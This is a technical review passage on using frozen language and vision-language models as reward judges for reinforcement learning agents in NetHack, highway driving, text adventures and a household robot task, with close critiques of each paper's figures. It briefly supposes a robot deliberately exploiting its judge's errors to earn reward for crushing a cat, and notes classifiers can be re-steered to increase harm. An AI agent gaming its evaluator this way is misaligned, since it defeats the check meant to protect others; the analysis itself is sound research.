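The size of the judge mattered for Motif in 2023 but apparently not a year later. Klissarov and colleagues found that larger Llama 2 models led to higher success on the third-level staircase, and that agents trained with the 70B model found the Oracle much more consistently than those trained with the 7B and 13B models. Zheng and colleagues reran Motif with Llama 3.1 and saw no significant difference between the 8B and 70B models on the game score or the Oracle. The simplest explanation is that the newer 8B model recognizes good news in a short message well enough that a better judge can't add much. Zheng and colleagues then used the 8B model for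 ONI without comparing the two sizes there.

Running the judge on four GPUs instead of one also produced no significant change in performance, despite yielding many more labels. Zheng and colleagues then kept only a random 10% or 1% of the labels and trained agents to find the Oracle. With 1%, retrieval did much worse, while classification performed about as well as with the full set. Retrieval looks labels up in a table, so it can't reward an unlabelled message, whereas a classifier can learn from a few thousand examples that killing monsters is good. This is the clearest advantage of the distilled reward model in these experiments, although only the Oracle task was tested. Motif also held up when its data was cut from 500,000 pairs to about 100,000, but its performance collapsed at a few tens of thousands.

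### Opposite goals

Zheng and colleagues changed the prompt to test whether it could steer the agent's style of play. One version told the language model to prefer agents that collect gold but avoid fighting, and the other to prefer agents that fight but avoid gold. They trained agents with retrieval and no environment reward. Agents trained with the first prompt collected more gold, and those trained with the second killed more monsters.

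The word-similarity method failed this test. Its two agents behaved almost identically, because both goal sentences mention gold and monsters, and adding up the words loses the difference between "prefer" and "never prefer". This is much better evidence for the value of a language model than the results on the four main tasks. But the comparison was not quite equal, because the word-similarity method had only the goal sentence, while the judge's prompt contained worked examples with labels changed to suit each goal. For example, picking up five gold pieces was FOO in one version and BAR in the other.

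Motif had produced similar results without worked examples. Klissarov and colleagues added a short description of the preferred style to a prompt that otherwise gave no hints. Compared with agents trained with the unaltered prompt, those trained with a prompt favouring gold collected 106% more of it, and those trained with one favouring combat killed 150% more monsters. Agents trained with a prompt favouring going down the dungeon descended only 17% more. Because the combat prompt made no exception for the pet, the judge also favoured attacking it, which had been among the least preferred events under the unaltered prompt.

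## Driving and manipulation: graded scores and the weight they get

In NetHack, ranked rewards brought no significant gain over binary ones, and ordinary events earned no reward because the judge had instructions to reject them. A scale from 0 to 10 has no natural neutral point, so if the judge gives an uneventful step a 7, the designer has to decide whether to reward the step, penalize it or do neither.

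Whether extra rating levels help depends on the task. *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) compared two, three and four levels of rating as training data for a robot's reward model. Two levels suited sweeping a puck into a hole, since the puck is either in the hole or not. Three levels suited opening a drawer, since a drawer can also be partly open.

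### Three ways to add a score

*Are LLMs The Way Forward?* (Anvar, Chen and colleagues, 2025) added graded scores to the reward for an agent driving a simulated car on a highway. The agent observes its speed and its time to collision (the seconds before it would hit another vehicle) in the left, current and right lanes. At each step it speeds up, slows down, changes lane or does nothing. A crash ends the episode.

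The judge was either Qwen3-14B or Gemma3-12B, two open models small enough to run on one graphics card. The prompt includes the action, along with the car's speed and the time to collision in its current lane before and after the action. The judge scores the action from 0 (very unsafe or inefficient) to 10 (excellent), with instructions to put avoiding collisions first but to favour about 30 metres per second when that is safe. The prompt leaves out the neighbouring lanes, so the judge has no information about whether a car that braked could have overtaken instead.

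A program divides the score by 10 to get s, which lies between 0 and 1. The environment reward r has the same range, rises with speed and drops in a collision. Anvar and colleagues combined the two in three ways:

- **dense**: r' = r + λs, with λ = 1
- **averaged**: r' = 0.5r + 0.5s
- **centred**: r' = r + (s − 0.5), then rescaled to lie between 0 and 1

The dense scheme is the usual shaping bonus with β = 1. The centred scheme treats a score of 5 as neutral, so, before rescaling, a 7 adds 0.2 and a 3 subtracts 0.2.

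### How a high score pays for survival

By default, a collision subtracts 1 from the reward, driving in the right-hand lane adds 0.1, and driving at top speed adds 0.4, according to Farama's *Highway*, part of the simulator's documentation. Farama's code then maps the range from −1 to 0.5 onto the range from 0 to 1. Outside the right-hand lane and without a collision, a car therefore gets about 0.67 per step if it always drives slowly and about 0.93 if it always drives at top speed.

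Suppose driving fast carries a 0.5% risk of a crash at each step and driving slowly carries none. With no time limit and γ = 0.98, the value Anvar and colleagues used, the slow car's return is 0.67 / (1 − 0.98) = 33.5. The fast car collects later rewards only if it hasn't crashed, so its return is 0.93 / (1 − 0.98 × 0.995) ≈ 37.3.

Now suppose that the judge gives both cars an 8 at every step.

| Added to the reward at each step | Return, fast | Return, slow |
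|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 37.3 | 33.5 |
| The score, 0.8 | 69.5 | 73.5 |
| The score minus the midpoint, 0.3 | 49.4 | 48.5 |

The judge gives both cars the same score, 0.8 per step, but adding it to the reward makes slow driving the better policy. The scores add up to 40 for the slow car, which never crashes, and only about 32 on average for the fast car, which might. Subtracting the midpoint from each score reduces these totals to 15 and 12, which makes fast driving the better policy again.

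The agent still gets some reward just for surviving. If the crash risk were 0.6%, driving fast would give the higher return under the environment reward alone, but adding the extra 0.3 would make driving slowly better. To remove all of this survival reward, the designer would have to subtract 0.8, the score the judge gives ordinary driving. Hounwanou and colleagues note that the form of a scoring prompt affects the distribution of scores, so the right number to subtract may change with the wording. Potential-based shaping avoids this problem, because under it a constant score can't change which policy is best.

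Subtracting too much has the opposite effect and can make an early crash attractive, which is why Farama forbids negative rewards in the simulator.

The centred scheme runs into trouble at its last step. Before rescaling, r + s − 0.5 lies between −0.5 and 1.5. To bring that range to between 0 and 1, a program has to add 0.5 and divide by 2:

(r + s − 0.5 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.5r + 0.5s

This is the averaged scheme, so the rescaling adds back the midpoint that the centring removed. The dense reward is twice the averaged one. All three schemes therefore rank every policy in the same order, and in the example all three favour the slow car. The rescaling was also unnecessary with the default weights, because a car that hasn't crashed gets at least 0.67 from the environment, so its centred reward could not have fallen below 0.17.

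### Safer cars and slower cars

Anvar and colleagues trained each agent for 20,000 or 50,000 steps on a simplified highway, then tested it for 100 episodes on each of three roads. The table gives results for the standard highway. Each cell shows the share of episodes without a crash, followed by a speed score, which is 0 for an average of 20 metres per second and 1 for an average of 30.

| Training reward | 20,000 steps | 50,000 steps |
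|---|---|---|
| Environment reward alone | 63% / 0.83 | 89% / 0.68 |
| Qwen, dense | 92% / 0.57 | 91% / 0.32 |
| Qwen, averaged | 73% / 0.77 | 57% / 0.78 |
| Qwen, centred | 96% / 0.50 | 80% / 0.70 |
| Gemma, dense | 95% / 0.23 | 95% / 0.23 |
| Gemma, averaged | 100% / 0.35 | 99% / 0.26 |
| Gemma, centred | 94% / 0.48 | 97% / 0.22 |

The language models also drove the car themselves, without any training. Qwen avoided a crash in 87% of episodes and Gemma in 91%, but their speed scores were only 0.23 and 0.07, although the prompt set a target of about 30 metres per second. In one test case, the time to collision was 1 second in the current lane and 4 seconds in the right lane. The prompt recommended changing lanes in this situation, but both models slowed down instead.

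The clearest benefit of the scores comes early in training. After 20,000 steps, all six agents with a judge crashed less often than the agent without one, but they were also slower. With more training, the agent without a judge also became safer and slower. After 50,000 steps, the agent without a judge crashed less often than two of the three Qwen agents.

The averaged and centred rows show how much of the remaining variation may be chance. Their rewards are identical if the program followed the published formulas, yet after 50,000 steps the two Qwen agents' success rates differed by 23 percentage points. That gap is too large to come only from the chance variation in 100 test episodes, so the two training runs must have produced different policies. Anvar and colleagues trained the baseline with a single random seed and report no repeat runs for the other agents. They attribute the differences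 between schemes to how each one balances the two signals, but the formulas rule this out. The dense scheme could still behave differently, since doubling all rewards can change how a neural network learns.

The difference between the judges is more credible. On the standard highway, the Gemma agent was slower than the Qwen agent in all six comparisons that used the same scheme and training length. Gemma also drove more slowly than Qwen when the models themselves controlled the car. This suggests that Gemma's scores favoured slow driving more than Qwen's did.

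On the harder merging road, the agent trained without a judge succeeded 73% of the time after 50,000 steps. With a language model as the driver, the success rate was 31% for Qwen and 75% for Gemma. The agents trained with scores ranged from 54% (Qwen, averaged) to 98% (Gemma, averaged). That 98% is well above the results for both reinforcement learning alone (73%) and Gemma alone (75%), although Anvar and colleagues describe such agents as consistently falling between the two.

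The simulator also inflates slow drivers' safety scores, because other vehicles pull ahead and leave them on an emptier road. An agent can therefore score well on safety without having learned to handle traffic.

The two remaining possible explanations for the slow driving are that the judge gives higher scores to slower cars, or that it gives high scores to nearly everything and so rewards survival. Anvar and colleagues don't report the distribution of scores, which would help to tell them apart. They also didn't train an agent with a constant bonus of, say, 0.8 per step. If that agent became just as safe and just as slow, the judge's scores for driving would have contributed nothing beyond a constant bonus.

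### Simulated human bias

Nazir and Banerjee (2025), in *Zero-Shot LLMs in Human-in-the-Loop RL*, used the same simulator to compare feedback from a language model with biased human feedback. They generated the human feedback with three sets of rules instead of using real people: a balanced trainer, an aggressive one that favours speed and frequent lane changes, and a reckless one that favours abrupt manoeuvres.

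An initial agent generated driving records, the chosen source of feedback adjusted the reward at each step, and a new agent learned from the adjusted records. The judge was Mistral 7B, a small open model. It received the state, the action, the reward and whether the car had crashed. It rated the action as effective, ineffective or neutral, which changed the reward by +0.5, −0.5 or 0. It also judged whether the environment's reward was appropriate, which added 0.2 if so and subtracted 0.2 if not.

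Adjusting the reward by the answer to the second question can move it in the wrong direction. If the environment gives too little reward for a good action, the judge should answer "inappropriate", and the program subtracts another 0.2. If the environment rightly gives a low reward for a crash, the answer "appropriate" adds 0.2. The adjustment helps when the reward is too high, as in the sample answer Nazir and Banerjee print, where the car has crashed but still received a small positive reward.

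In another condition, Mistral checked the aggressive trainer's scores and replaced those it flagged as biased. In one example, it changed the score for a step with a collision from 4 to −1.5.

The researchers also tested the method on Reacher, a simulated two-joint arm that must bring its fingertip to a target. Its reward is always negative, and values closer to zero are better.

| Source of feedback | Highway: reward | Highway: steps survived, of 40 | Reacher: reward |
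|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced rules | 28.472 | 40 | −38.2 |
| Aggressive rules | 5.863 | 7 | −80.3 |
| Reckless rules | 1.840 | 3 | −30.0 |
| Mistral | 28.472 | 40 | −11.6 |
| Aggressive rules corrected by Mistral | 28.472 | 40 | −12.2 |

Nazir and Banerjee cite the 94% drop in reward with the reckless rules to conclude that even minor biases in human feedback can do serious damage, but these biases are not minor. Both biased trainers subtract 2 points for staying in lane and another 2 for having a clear road ahead. A car that does both can earn back at most 2 points from the speed rules (aggressive) or 1 (reckless), plus at most 1 from the environment. Careful driving therefore loses points at every step, and a crash stops the losses. This reverses the survival payment and would explain why the cars lasted only seven and three steps.

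The size of the feedback differed too. The aggressive rules can change the reward by up to 6 points per step, while Mistral can change it by only 0.7. A fair test of bias would give both the same scale and the same average score.

Three of the highway agents also had the same reward to three decimal places, which is odd. The balanced-rules and Mistral agents tied in two harder traffic scenarios as well, at 14.174 with a congested right lane and 13.299 with a slow vehicle ahead. The agents had probably learned the same behaviour and then faced the same test episodes. An agent trained without any feedback might have learned it too, but Nazir and Banerjee didn't include one, so we can't tell whether Mistral's judgements helped, or whether its corrections did more than cancel the harmful rules.

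The shared behaviour was probably slow driving. With the simulator's default reward, a car that stays in the right-hand lane at 20 metres per second gets about 0.73 per step, or 29.3 over 40 steps. At top speed it would get 40. Nazir and Banerjee call these results near-optimal, but a reward of 28.472 without a crash implies an average speed of no more than about 22 metres per second.

On Reacher, Mistral's feedback led to a much better result than the balanced rules did, and the reckless rules also beat the balanced ones. The highest highway reward, 29.431, came from aggressive feedback passed through a learned reward model. Unbiased feedback was therefore not consistently the best, but the paper reports no repeat runs, so it is unclear how much of the variation is due to chance.

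*Self-correcting Reward Shaping via Language Models for Reinforcement Learning Agents in Games* (2025) used a human expert to set reward weights rather than to judge behaviour. After each round of training in a driving game, either the expert or a language model saw the agent's results and chose new weights for the parts of its reward. With the language model choosing, the agent's success rate rose from 12.4% to 73.6% in one round and eventually reached 80.4%. With the expert choosing, it started at 0% and reached 93.6% in the fourth round, but the expert's next weights reduced it to 26%.

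### A bonus that fades as the robot improves

*LaGEA* adjusts the weight automatically. After each episode, a frozen vision-language model, Qwen-2.5-VL-3B, looks at frames of a simulated robot arm and fills in a form with success or failure, an error from a short list (such as a failed grasp or a bad approach direction) and a suggested fix. Another model turns this diagnosis into a list of numbers, which small trained networks make comparable with the camera images.

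The bonus x for a step combines two changes: how much closer the image has moved to the goal, and how much closer it has moved to the diagnosis. It lies between −1 and 1. The environment reward r is 1 for success and −1 otherwise, and the agent trains on

r' = r + mρx

Here m is 1 when r is negative and 0 when it is positive, so the bonus disappears on success. The weight ρ depends on an estimate of progress, P, between 0 and 1:

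ρ = ρ_min + (ρ_max − ρ_min)(1 − P)

With ρ_min = 0.1 and ρ_max = 0.5, for example, the weight is 0.42 when P is 0.2 and 0.14 when P is 0.9. P is either a running average of the success rate or the square of the share of recent steps on which the robot seemed to move towards the goal, whichever is larger.

The second number partly protects against false positives. If a robot that never succeeds appears to make progress on 90% of its steps, P is at least 0.81 and the weight falls close to its minimum. But real progress towards a first success also shrinks the bonus.

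The limits on ρ and x are another safeguard. Because ρ is below 1, the bonus can never cancel the −1 for an unfinished step. The robot's reward is negative on every step short of the goal, however favourable the diagnosis, so it can't gain by waiting.

On ten tasks with randomly placed goals, *LaGEA* succeeded 70.4% of the time on average over five runs. An earlier system that also used a vision-language model reached 64.6%, and the sparse reward alone 49.8%. On four tasks with a different simulated robot, the figures were 51.7%, 44.2% and 34.2% over three runs. The paper describes the 7.5-point gain over the earlier system on these four tasks as 17% absolute, but 17% is the relative gain.

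The researchers tested the effect of the fading with an ablation (a test that removes one part of a system), fixing the weight and keeping every other part. Average success over six tasks fell from 98.9% to 80%. Success fell from 93% to 13% at pressing a button and from 100% to 67% at pushing a puck, but stayed at 100% on the other four tasks. With three runs per task, the averages and standard deviations imply that four poor runs out of 18 account for the whole difference.

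The button task is also a poor guide to what fading contributes, because success on it dropped to between 10% and 30% when the researchers removed or replaced any of four other parts. The ablation compares fading with only one fixed weight, of unstated size, so a smaller fixed weight might have worked as well. None of the ablations tests separately whether dropping the bonus on success helps.

*MaxIM* (2026) tests this more directly, though its agent is a language model that learns to summarize long texts piece by piece. Accuracy was 54.4% with the task reward alone and 57.1% with a constant bonus added. When the bonus faded to zero between 45% and 60% of the way through training, accuracy rose to 66.4%. Starting the fade much earlier or later gave about 61%. Most of the gain therefore depended on removing the bonus and on when it was removed.

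The main argument for tying the bonus's weight to the agent's success rate instead of the step count is that a designer can't know in advance when to lower it. *X-Tree* (2026) ties the weight to success for language-model agents. On a simulated shopping site, the weight fell from 0.71 when the agent succeeded 2% of the time to 0.11 when it succeeded 72% of the time. A rule like this keeps the bonus large for as long as the agent fails, whether it fails because the task is hard or because the bonus rewards the wrong behaviour.

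## Text adventures and a household robot: judging harm instead of progress

A frozen language model can also judge whether an agent is doing harm. Potential-based shaping doesn't work here because it preserves the original task's best policy. If stealing something is the best way to score points, the model's judgement has to change which policy is best.

### Flagging commands in text adventures

Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021), in *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, measured how much harm agents do while pursuing points. Their benchmark, Jiminy Cricket, consists of 25 text adventures by the 1980s game company Infocom. The player reads a description of a scene and types commands such as "open the door". Over six months, annotators went through more than 400,000 lines of the games' source code, marked harmful and helpful acts, and rated their severity from 1 to 3. Trespassing counts as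 1, theft as 2 and killing a person as 3. An episode's harm score is the total severity of the agent's harmful acts towards others.

The games often reward such acts. In walkthroughs written by experts, 17.2% of the actions that earned points were annotated as immoral.

The agent, called CALM, uses a small language model to propose commands that suit the scene. A network then estimates each command's value Q(c, a), the return the agent can expect after taking action a in context c. The agent picks a command at random, with probabilities proportional to e^Q, so it usually picks one with a high value.

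The judge is RoBERTa-large, which the researchers first fine-tuned on short everyday scenarios labelled right or wrong, then froze. A program turns each command into a sentence, such as "I take the painting." The judge gives the sentence a score f(a) for how immoral it is. If the score is above a threshold τ, the program subtracts a fixed penalty k from the command's value:

Q'(c, a) = Q(c, a) − k, if f(a) > τ
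Q'(c, a) = Q(c, a), otherwise

The penalty is 10 and the threshold is 0.39. (The paper writes the penalty as γ, which stands for the discount factor here.)

Suppose the agent can take a painting, with a value of 5, or walk on, with a value of 4. Without a judge, it takes the painting 73% of the time. If the judge flags the theft, its value falls to −5, and the agent takes the painting about once in 8,000 choices. This is nearly a ban, but a theft with a starting value of 15 would still be the more likely choice. If the judge flags every command on the list, the penalties cancel out, because only the differences between values matter.

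Hendrycks and colleagues set the threshold so that the judge would flag 10% of harmless commands in a test set. Harmful commands are rare in these games, so most flagged commands are probably harmless. These mistakes don't seem to have hindered the agent much, presumably because it usually had other useful commands to choose from.

### A penalty on the choice or on the reward

This method is policy shaping, in which the verdict changes how the agent picks actions but not its reward. Hendrycks and colleagues compared it with reward shaping, in which the program subtracts 0.5 from the reward after each flagged action.

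With reward shaping, the agent has to do something harmful, usually more than once, before its estimate of that action's value falls. Policy shaping applies from the first step, even to commands the agent has never tried. Agents with policy shaping did less harm than the unguided agent throughout training and at the end, which matters if mistakes during training can hurt someone.

A reward penalty has other advantages. It affects earlier decisions, so if the only way out of a cellar is to hurt someone, training also lowers the value of going into the cellar. It also comes after the action, when the judge could take the consequences into account. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that consequences sometimes determine whether an action was wrong.

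The table gives averages over all 25 games, each played from five starting points. The perfect judge uses the benchmark's own annotations.

| Use of the verdict | Harm score | Share of game completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.13 | 3.68% |
| Reward penalty | 2.15 | 3.68% |
| Policy shaping | 1.90 | 3.64% |
| Policy shaping, no threshold | 2.42 | 3.08% |
| Policy shaping, judge of pleasantness | 2.44 | 3.96% |
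| Reward penalty, perfect judge | 1.26 | 3.64% |
| Policy shaping, perfect judge | 0.13 | 3.52% |

With the same judge, policy shaping reduced harm by 39% and the reward penalty reduced it by 31%. Neither had much effect on progress through the games. The paper's text gives a 64% reduction for policy shaping, which doesn't match the paper's own averages.

However, the two penalties differ greatly in size. An action's value is an estimate of its return, so once the agent has learned the effect of a 0.5 reward penalty, the value of a flagged action is about 0.5 lower, while policy shaping lowers it by 10. If a theft earns 5 points, the agent still gets 4.5 after the reward penalty. The experiment therefore can't show whether policy shaping is the better method or the 0.5 penalty was too small. A reward penalty of 10 would have been a fairer comparison.

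Policy shaping with a perfect judge reduced the harm score to 0.13, so nearly all the harm that remained with RoBERTa came from RoBERTa's mistakes. RoBERTa answered only 63.4% of a hard set of moral questions correctly, and its only input in the games was the command, such as "I take the painting," which doesn't indicate who owns the painting.

Removing the threshold made both results worse. Without it, the program subtracts 10 times the score, so two harmless commands with scores of 0.05 and 0.3 lose 0.5 and 3 points of value. That difference is mostly noise, but it can easily change which command the agent picks. With the threshold, neither command loses anything.

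Another version replaced the judge with a model that estimates how pleasant a situation is, and flagged commands that scored low. It prevented less harm overall than the moral judge but was better at preventing the most severe acts, for which the average harm score fell from 0.054 to 0.040. Which judge is better depends on how much worse a killing is than a theft. On the 1-to-3 scale, a killing is only one and a half times as bad.

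These agents completed less than 4% of each game, so the results are weak evidence about more capable agents. The expert walkthroughs include few unnecessary immoral actions but still have an average harm score of 14.12, so some harm is evidently part of the intended solutions. An agent good enough to finish the games would probably lose points under the same penalty.

### What counts as harm

The perfect judge is perfect only by the standard of the annotators, who marked an act as harmful if it was bad in at least one respect, whatever might justify it. Ammanabrolu, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Aligning to Social Norms and Values in Interactive Narratives*, had five crowdworkers judge each of 210 annotated situations in context. The workers agreed with the annotation about whether the act was good or bad 67% of the time, and with each other in 83% of pairs.

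The same researchers built an agent, GALAD, that applies the judgement even earlier, when training the model that proposes commands. Delphi, a judge model with 11 billion parameters, estimates the probability that each example command is bad, and the program multiplies the example's weight in training by one minus that probability. A command rated 90% likely to be bad counts a tenth as much as a harmless one, so the trained model seldom suggests anything like it. Delphi doesn't need to run while the agent plays.

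Ammanabrolu and colleagues then added either reward shaping or policy shaping to GALAD, using a smaller version of the judge. Their harm score ignores severity, so the figures aren't comparable with those above.

| Agent | Harm score | Share of game completed |
|---|---|---|
| GALAD | 1.26 | 3.76% |
| GALAD with policy shaping | 1.33 | 3.54% |
| GALAD with a reward penalty | 1.53 | 2.45% |

Policy shaping again did better than a reward penalty, which here also reduced the agent's progress by a third. The penalty grew with the judge's score, so the agent could lose reward for commands that were only a little suspicious. The researchers suggest that an agent finds it hard to learn from two competing signals. But most of GALAD's harmful suggestions had already been removed, so a second, weaker judge may have added little except mistakes.

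Two later systems change what the language model judges. In *Ethics in Action*, Li, Devidze and colleagues (2024) object that a fixed score for each action ignores the moral value of the resulting states. For example, breaking a window is a different act if someone is trapped inside. They constrain immoral behaviour during training, which lets the agent learn a trade-off between harm and performance.

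Sagar's *Patronus* keeps the penalty of 10 but divides the verdict into five values: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Qwen3-14B labels each annotated event as upholding, violating or not affecting each value. With equal weights of 0.2, violating a value incurs a penalty of 2 and upholding one earns a reward of 2. A lie that violates fairness but upholds loyalty therefore carries no net penalty. A designer can penalize such a lie by giving fairness more weight, which isn't possible with a single verdict of "wrong".

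### Steering an agent after training

Policy shaping doesn't have to happen during training. Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues, in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, took agents that had already learned to score points in ten text games and mixed their choices with those of a classifier:

π(a) = (1 − α) P_agent(a) + α P_classifier(a)

Here P_agent(a) is the trained agent's probability of choosing action a. P_classifier(a) is higher for actions less likely to involve a chosen attribute, such as killing or deception. At α = 0 the agent is unchanged, and at α = 1 the action probabilities come only from the classifier.

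The original agents earned 29.7% of the available points and committed 162 ethical violations for every 100 by an agent acting at random. With α = 0.5, they earned 15.6% and committed as many violations as the random agent. With α = 1, they earned 11.9%, no more than the random agent, and committed 95 violations for every 100 of its own. An agent trained with a value penalty like the one in Jiminy Cricket committed 106 but earned 27.7% of the points, which looks like a much better trade-off.

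The comparison is not quite fair to the mixture, because Mujtaba and colleagues steered against one attribute at a time and these totals count all of them. The mixture could do much better on the targeted attribute. For example, steering against deception with α = 0.5 reduced deception to 79% of the random agent's level, compared with 98% for the agent with the value penalty.

The formula explains the mixture's drawback. If the trained agent gives a harmful action a probability of 0.9, the action keeps a probability of at least 0.45 with α = 0.5, however certain the classifier is. Reducing it further requires a larger α, which also increases the classifier's influence on the choice among harmless actions, where its output isn't useful. A large value penalty almost eliminates the harmful action without changing how the agent ranks the harmless ones.

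The main attraction is that users can change the attribute or its weight without retraining the agent. They can also use this to increase harm. When Mujtaba and colleagues set the classifiers to favour violations, they undid much of what the agent with the value penalty had learned, and deception and killing came close to the level of the original agents.

### A robot, a fruit and a cat

Policy shaping requires a judgement before the agent acts. Whittingham's *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback on Alignment with Human Values* instead uses a judge that evaluates the whole episode afterwards.

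A robot in a simulated home, a grid of 14 by 12 tiles, has to reach a piece of fruit. A cat sits near the straight line between them. If the robot moves onto the cat's tile, it crushes the cat and leaves a bloodstain. The reward for reaching the fruit at step t is 1 − 0.9t/100, and an episode that lasts 100 steps without success earns nothing. Crushing the cat does not affect this reward. A robot trained with this reward reached the fruit in 99.0% of 10,000 episodes, but the cat survived in only 37.6%.

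Whittingham sent the images from all 10,000 episodes to GPT-4o-mini, a small model from OpenAI, at a cost of $20. The prompt says that the images show a domestic helper robot and that the model is a supervisor who gives feedback on it. It then asks three questions:

1. What happens in the images?
2. Do the robot's actions align with human values, and why?
3. Do they align with human values, true or false?

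The program used only the third answer. The first two were meant to make the model describe and consider the events before judging them. The prompt doesn't mention the cat, so the model had to infer that crushing one is bad.

| Verdict | Cat alive | Cat dead |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 3,748 | 188 |
| Not aligned | 12 | 6,052 |
| Total | 3,760 | 6,240 |

The model approved 188 of the 6,240 fatal episodes (3.0%) and rejected 12 of the 3,760 harmless ones (0.3%). In one mistaken approval, it mistook the bloodstain for a spill and gave the robot credit for trying to clean it up. It also sometimes got the order of events wrong, describing the robot as moving towards a stain that appeared only after the robot had passed.

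Training took about a million episodes, which would have cost thousands of dollars to judge directly, so Whittingham trained a distilled reward model on 8,000 of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts. The distilled model agreed with GPT-4o-mini on 97.6% of the other 2,000.

The distilled model may have been more accurate than GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o-mini's verdict matched the cat's fate in 98.0% of episodes, so a network that recognized every death would have agreed with GPT-4o-mini about 98% of the time. The distilled network received the positions of the robot, fruit and cat on the grid, so it could not misread a bloodstain. Whittingham suspects that it quickly learned to detect when the robot and the cat were on the same tile.

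### Cancelling the reward

The new reward pays for the task only if the distilled model approves of the episode:

r = 1 − ct/100, if the robot reaches the fruit and the verdict is good
r = w, if time runs out and the verdict is good
r = 0, otherwise

The constant c sets the penalty for taking longer, and w is a small reward for an episode in which the robot did no harm but didn't find the fruit. Whittingham continued training the original robot in two rounds of 13 million steps each, first with c = 0.9 and w = 0.01, then with c = 0.8 and w = 0.1.

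| Training so far | Fruit found | Cat survives | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 99.0% | 37.6% | 11.5 |
| After round 1 | 89.9% | 93.6% | 20.7 |
| After round 2 | 94.1% | 96.9% | 17.2 |

The improvement is even clearer when success means both finding the fruit and not killing the cat. The original robot did both in at most 37.6% of episodes, and the final one did both in at least 91.0%. The final robot's episodes were longer, partly because it had to go round the cat and partly because it sometimes hesitated nearby.

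Whittingham changed both constants for the second round and trained for longer, so it is unclear which change helped. We also don't know why the cat still died in 3.1% of episodes. A good control would be to replace the language model's verdict with the simulator's record of whether the cat is alive. If just as many cats died, the cause would be the training and not the judge.

### Adding, subtracting and cancelling in one episode

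Suppose the robot can reach the fruit in 10 steps by driving over the cat or in 12 steps by going round it. It could also stay where it is until time runs out. The table compares four rewards for each outcome. It assumes c = 0.9, correct verdicts and no reward for unfinished episodes, and it ignores discounting.

| Outcome | Task reward only | Add 0.5 for a good verdict | Subtract 0.5 for a bad verdict | Cancel after a bad verdict |
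|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over the cat | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.41 | 0 |
| Round the cat | 0.89 | 1.39 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Stay put | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

The task reward favours driving over the cat by a small margin, and all three uses of the verdict make going round it the best option. Adding and subtracting are equivalent here. Each outcome earns exactly 0.5 more when the program adds, so the ranking is the same. (This holds because the robot gets one verdict per episode, not one per step.)

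If the cat is sitting in a doorway and there is no way round, driving over it scores 0.41 more than staying put under addition or subtraction. A designer would need a bonus or penalty above 0.91 to prevent this, and above 9.1 if the fruit were worth ten times as much. Cancelling always removes the whole task reward, so it needs no such adjustment. It leaves killing the cat and staying put tied at zero, but the small reward w breaks the tie in favour of staying put.

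The reward for waiting has to stay below the reward for finishing late, or the robot will learn to wait. In the second round, Whittingham lowered c to 0.8 so that even the slowest success would receive 0.2, twice the reward for waiting.

Cancelling can't take away more than the reward at stake, so once the robot has crushed one cat, crushing another doesn't lower its reward any further. A separate penalty for each death would still give it a reason to stop. Cancelling also suits tasks that give the reward at the end. If a game awards points along the way, the program has to hold them back until the verdict arrives, which makes the reward sparser.

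Occasional wrong verdicts do little harm under any of these rules if they are random. If the model has a 3% chance of approving driving over the cat, doing so has an expected reward of about 0.03 under the cancelling rule, far below the 0.89 for going round. Mistakes that the robot can cause on purpose are more dangerous. If approaching from the left always made the blood look like a spill, the robot could drive over the cat from that side and earn the full 0.91.

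### "Align" and "violate"

In one version of the prompt, Whittingham asked whether the robot's actions "violate human values" instead of whether they "align with" them, to make serious harm count more in the model's verdicts. But nearly every verdict was negative, whether or not the cat had survived, so the verdicts were useless for training.

Whittingham doesn't explain this result or give the number of negative verdicts. A general tendency to answer "true" can't be the whole explanation, because the model answered "false" for 6,064 episodes with the original wording. Whatever the cause, a designer can easily catch the problem by checking the verdicts on a few dozen episodes with known outcomes.

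If nobody notices that the model judges every episode harmful, the consequences depend on how the program applies the verdict. If it cancels the reward, every episode earns zero and the robot learns nothing, which is obvious from the training curve. If it subtracts 0.5, every episode loses the same amount, and the robot learns to find the fruit as before, driving over the cat on the way. This looks like success unless somebody also records collisions with the cat.

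Other judges have the opposite problem and hardly respond to changes in wording. *It Is Not Seeing the Hazard* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) tested a safety score for a simulated racing car. The score comes from CLIP, the model that matches images to text, and measures how much closer the view from the car is to four captions about safe driving than to four about danger. It fell for about 20 steps before a collision, but probably not because CLIP had detected the obstacle. Negating the four safe captions barely changed the size of the fall, which was also larger when obstacles were far away than when they were near. The score seems to depend on how much the view resembles a car on a racetrack, which all the captions have in common, so it falls when the car leaves its line.

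### Less harm from doing less

A similar score nevertheless appeared to make driving safer in one setting. In *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026), Tetteh and Fleming trained cars with a method that already penalizes collisions, then added a bonus for views that resembled descriptions of good driving. They also fed a danger score into the collision penalty, but this had almost no effect. The share of episodes with very high collision costs fell from 31.6% to 19.4% on the hardest roads but rose from 14.0% to 32.7% on the easiest.

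The gain on the hardest roads may partly reflect cars that did very little. With the bonus, 28.6% of episodes there had no collision costs but almost no reward for driving, compared with 5.2% without it. Tetteh and Fleming's later study also used a constant in place of the bonus's confidence weight, which had changed with each image. The cars did about equally well, so at least that part of the judge's output wasn't needed.

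A robot that never moves will never crush a cat, so harm scores need to be paired with a measure of task success, as in the cat experiment.

### A correct reward and the wrong goal

In the cat experiment, the task reward left out something important. An agent can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward, a failure called goal misgeneralization. In a standard example, a mouse in a maze earns 10 points for reaching a piece of cheese. If the cheese is always in the top right corner during training, the mouse learns to go to that corner and still goes there when the cheese is somewhere else.

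Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, used GPT-4 to correct this habit. Two thirds of the way through training, they paused and asked GPT-4 what might go wrong in other mazes. In 80% of queries, it pointed out that the mouse couldn't tell the cheese from its location. They then ran the mouse in mazes with the cheese in random places and had GPT-4 compare pairs of its paths. A reward model learned from these preferences, and the mouse finished its training in the original mazes with the reward

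r' = λm + (1 − λ)r

where m is the reward model's output and r is the reward for reaching the cheese. With λ = 1, GPT-4's preferences replaced the original reward entirely.

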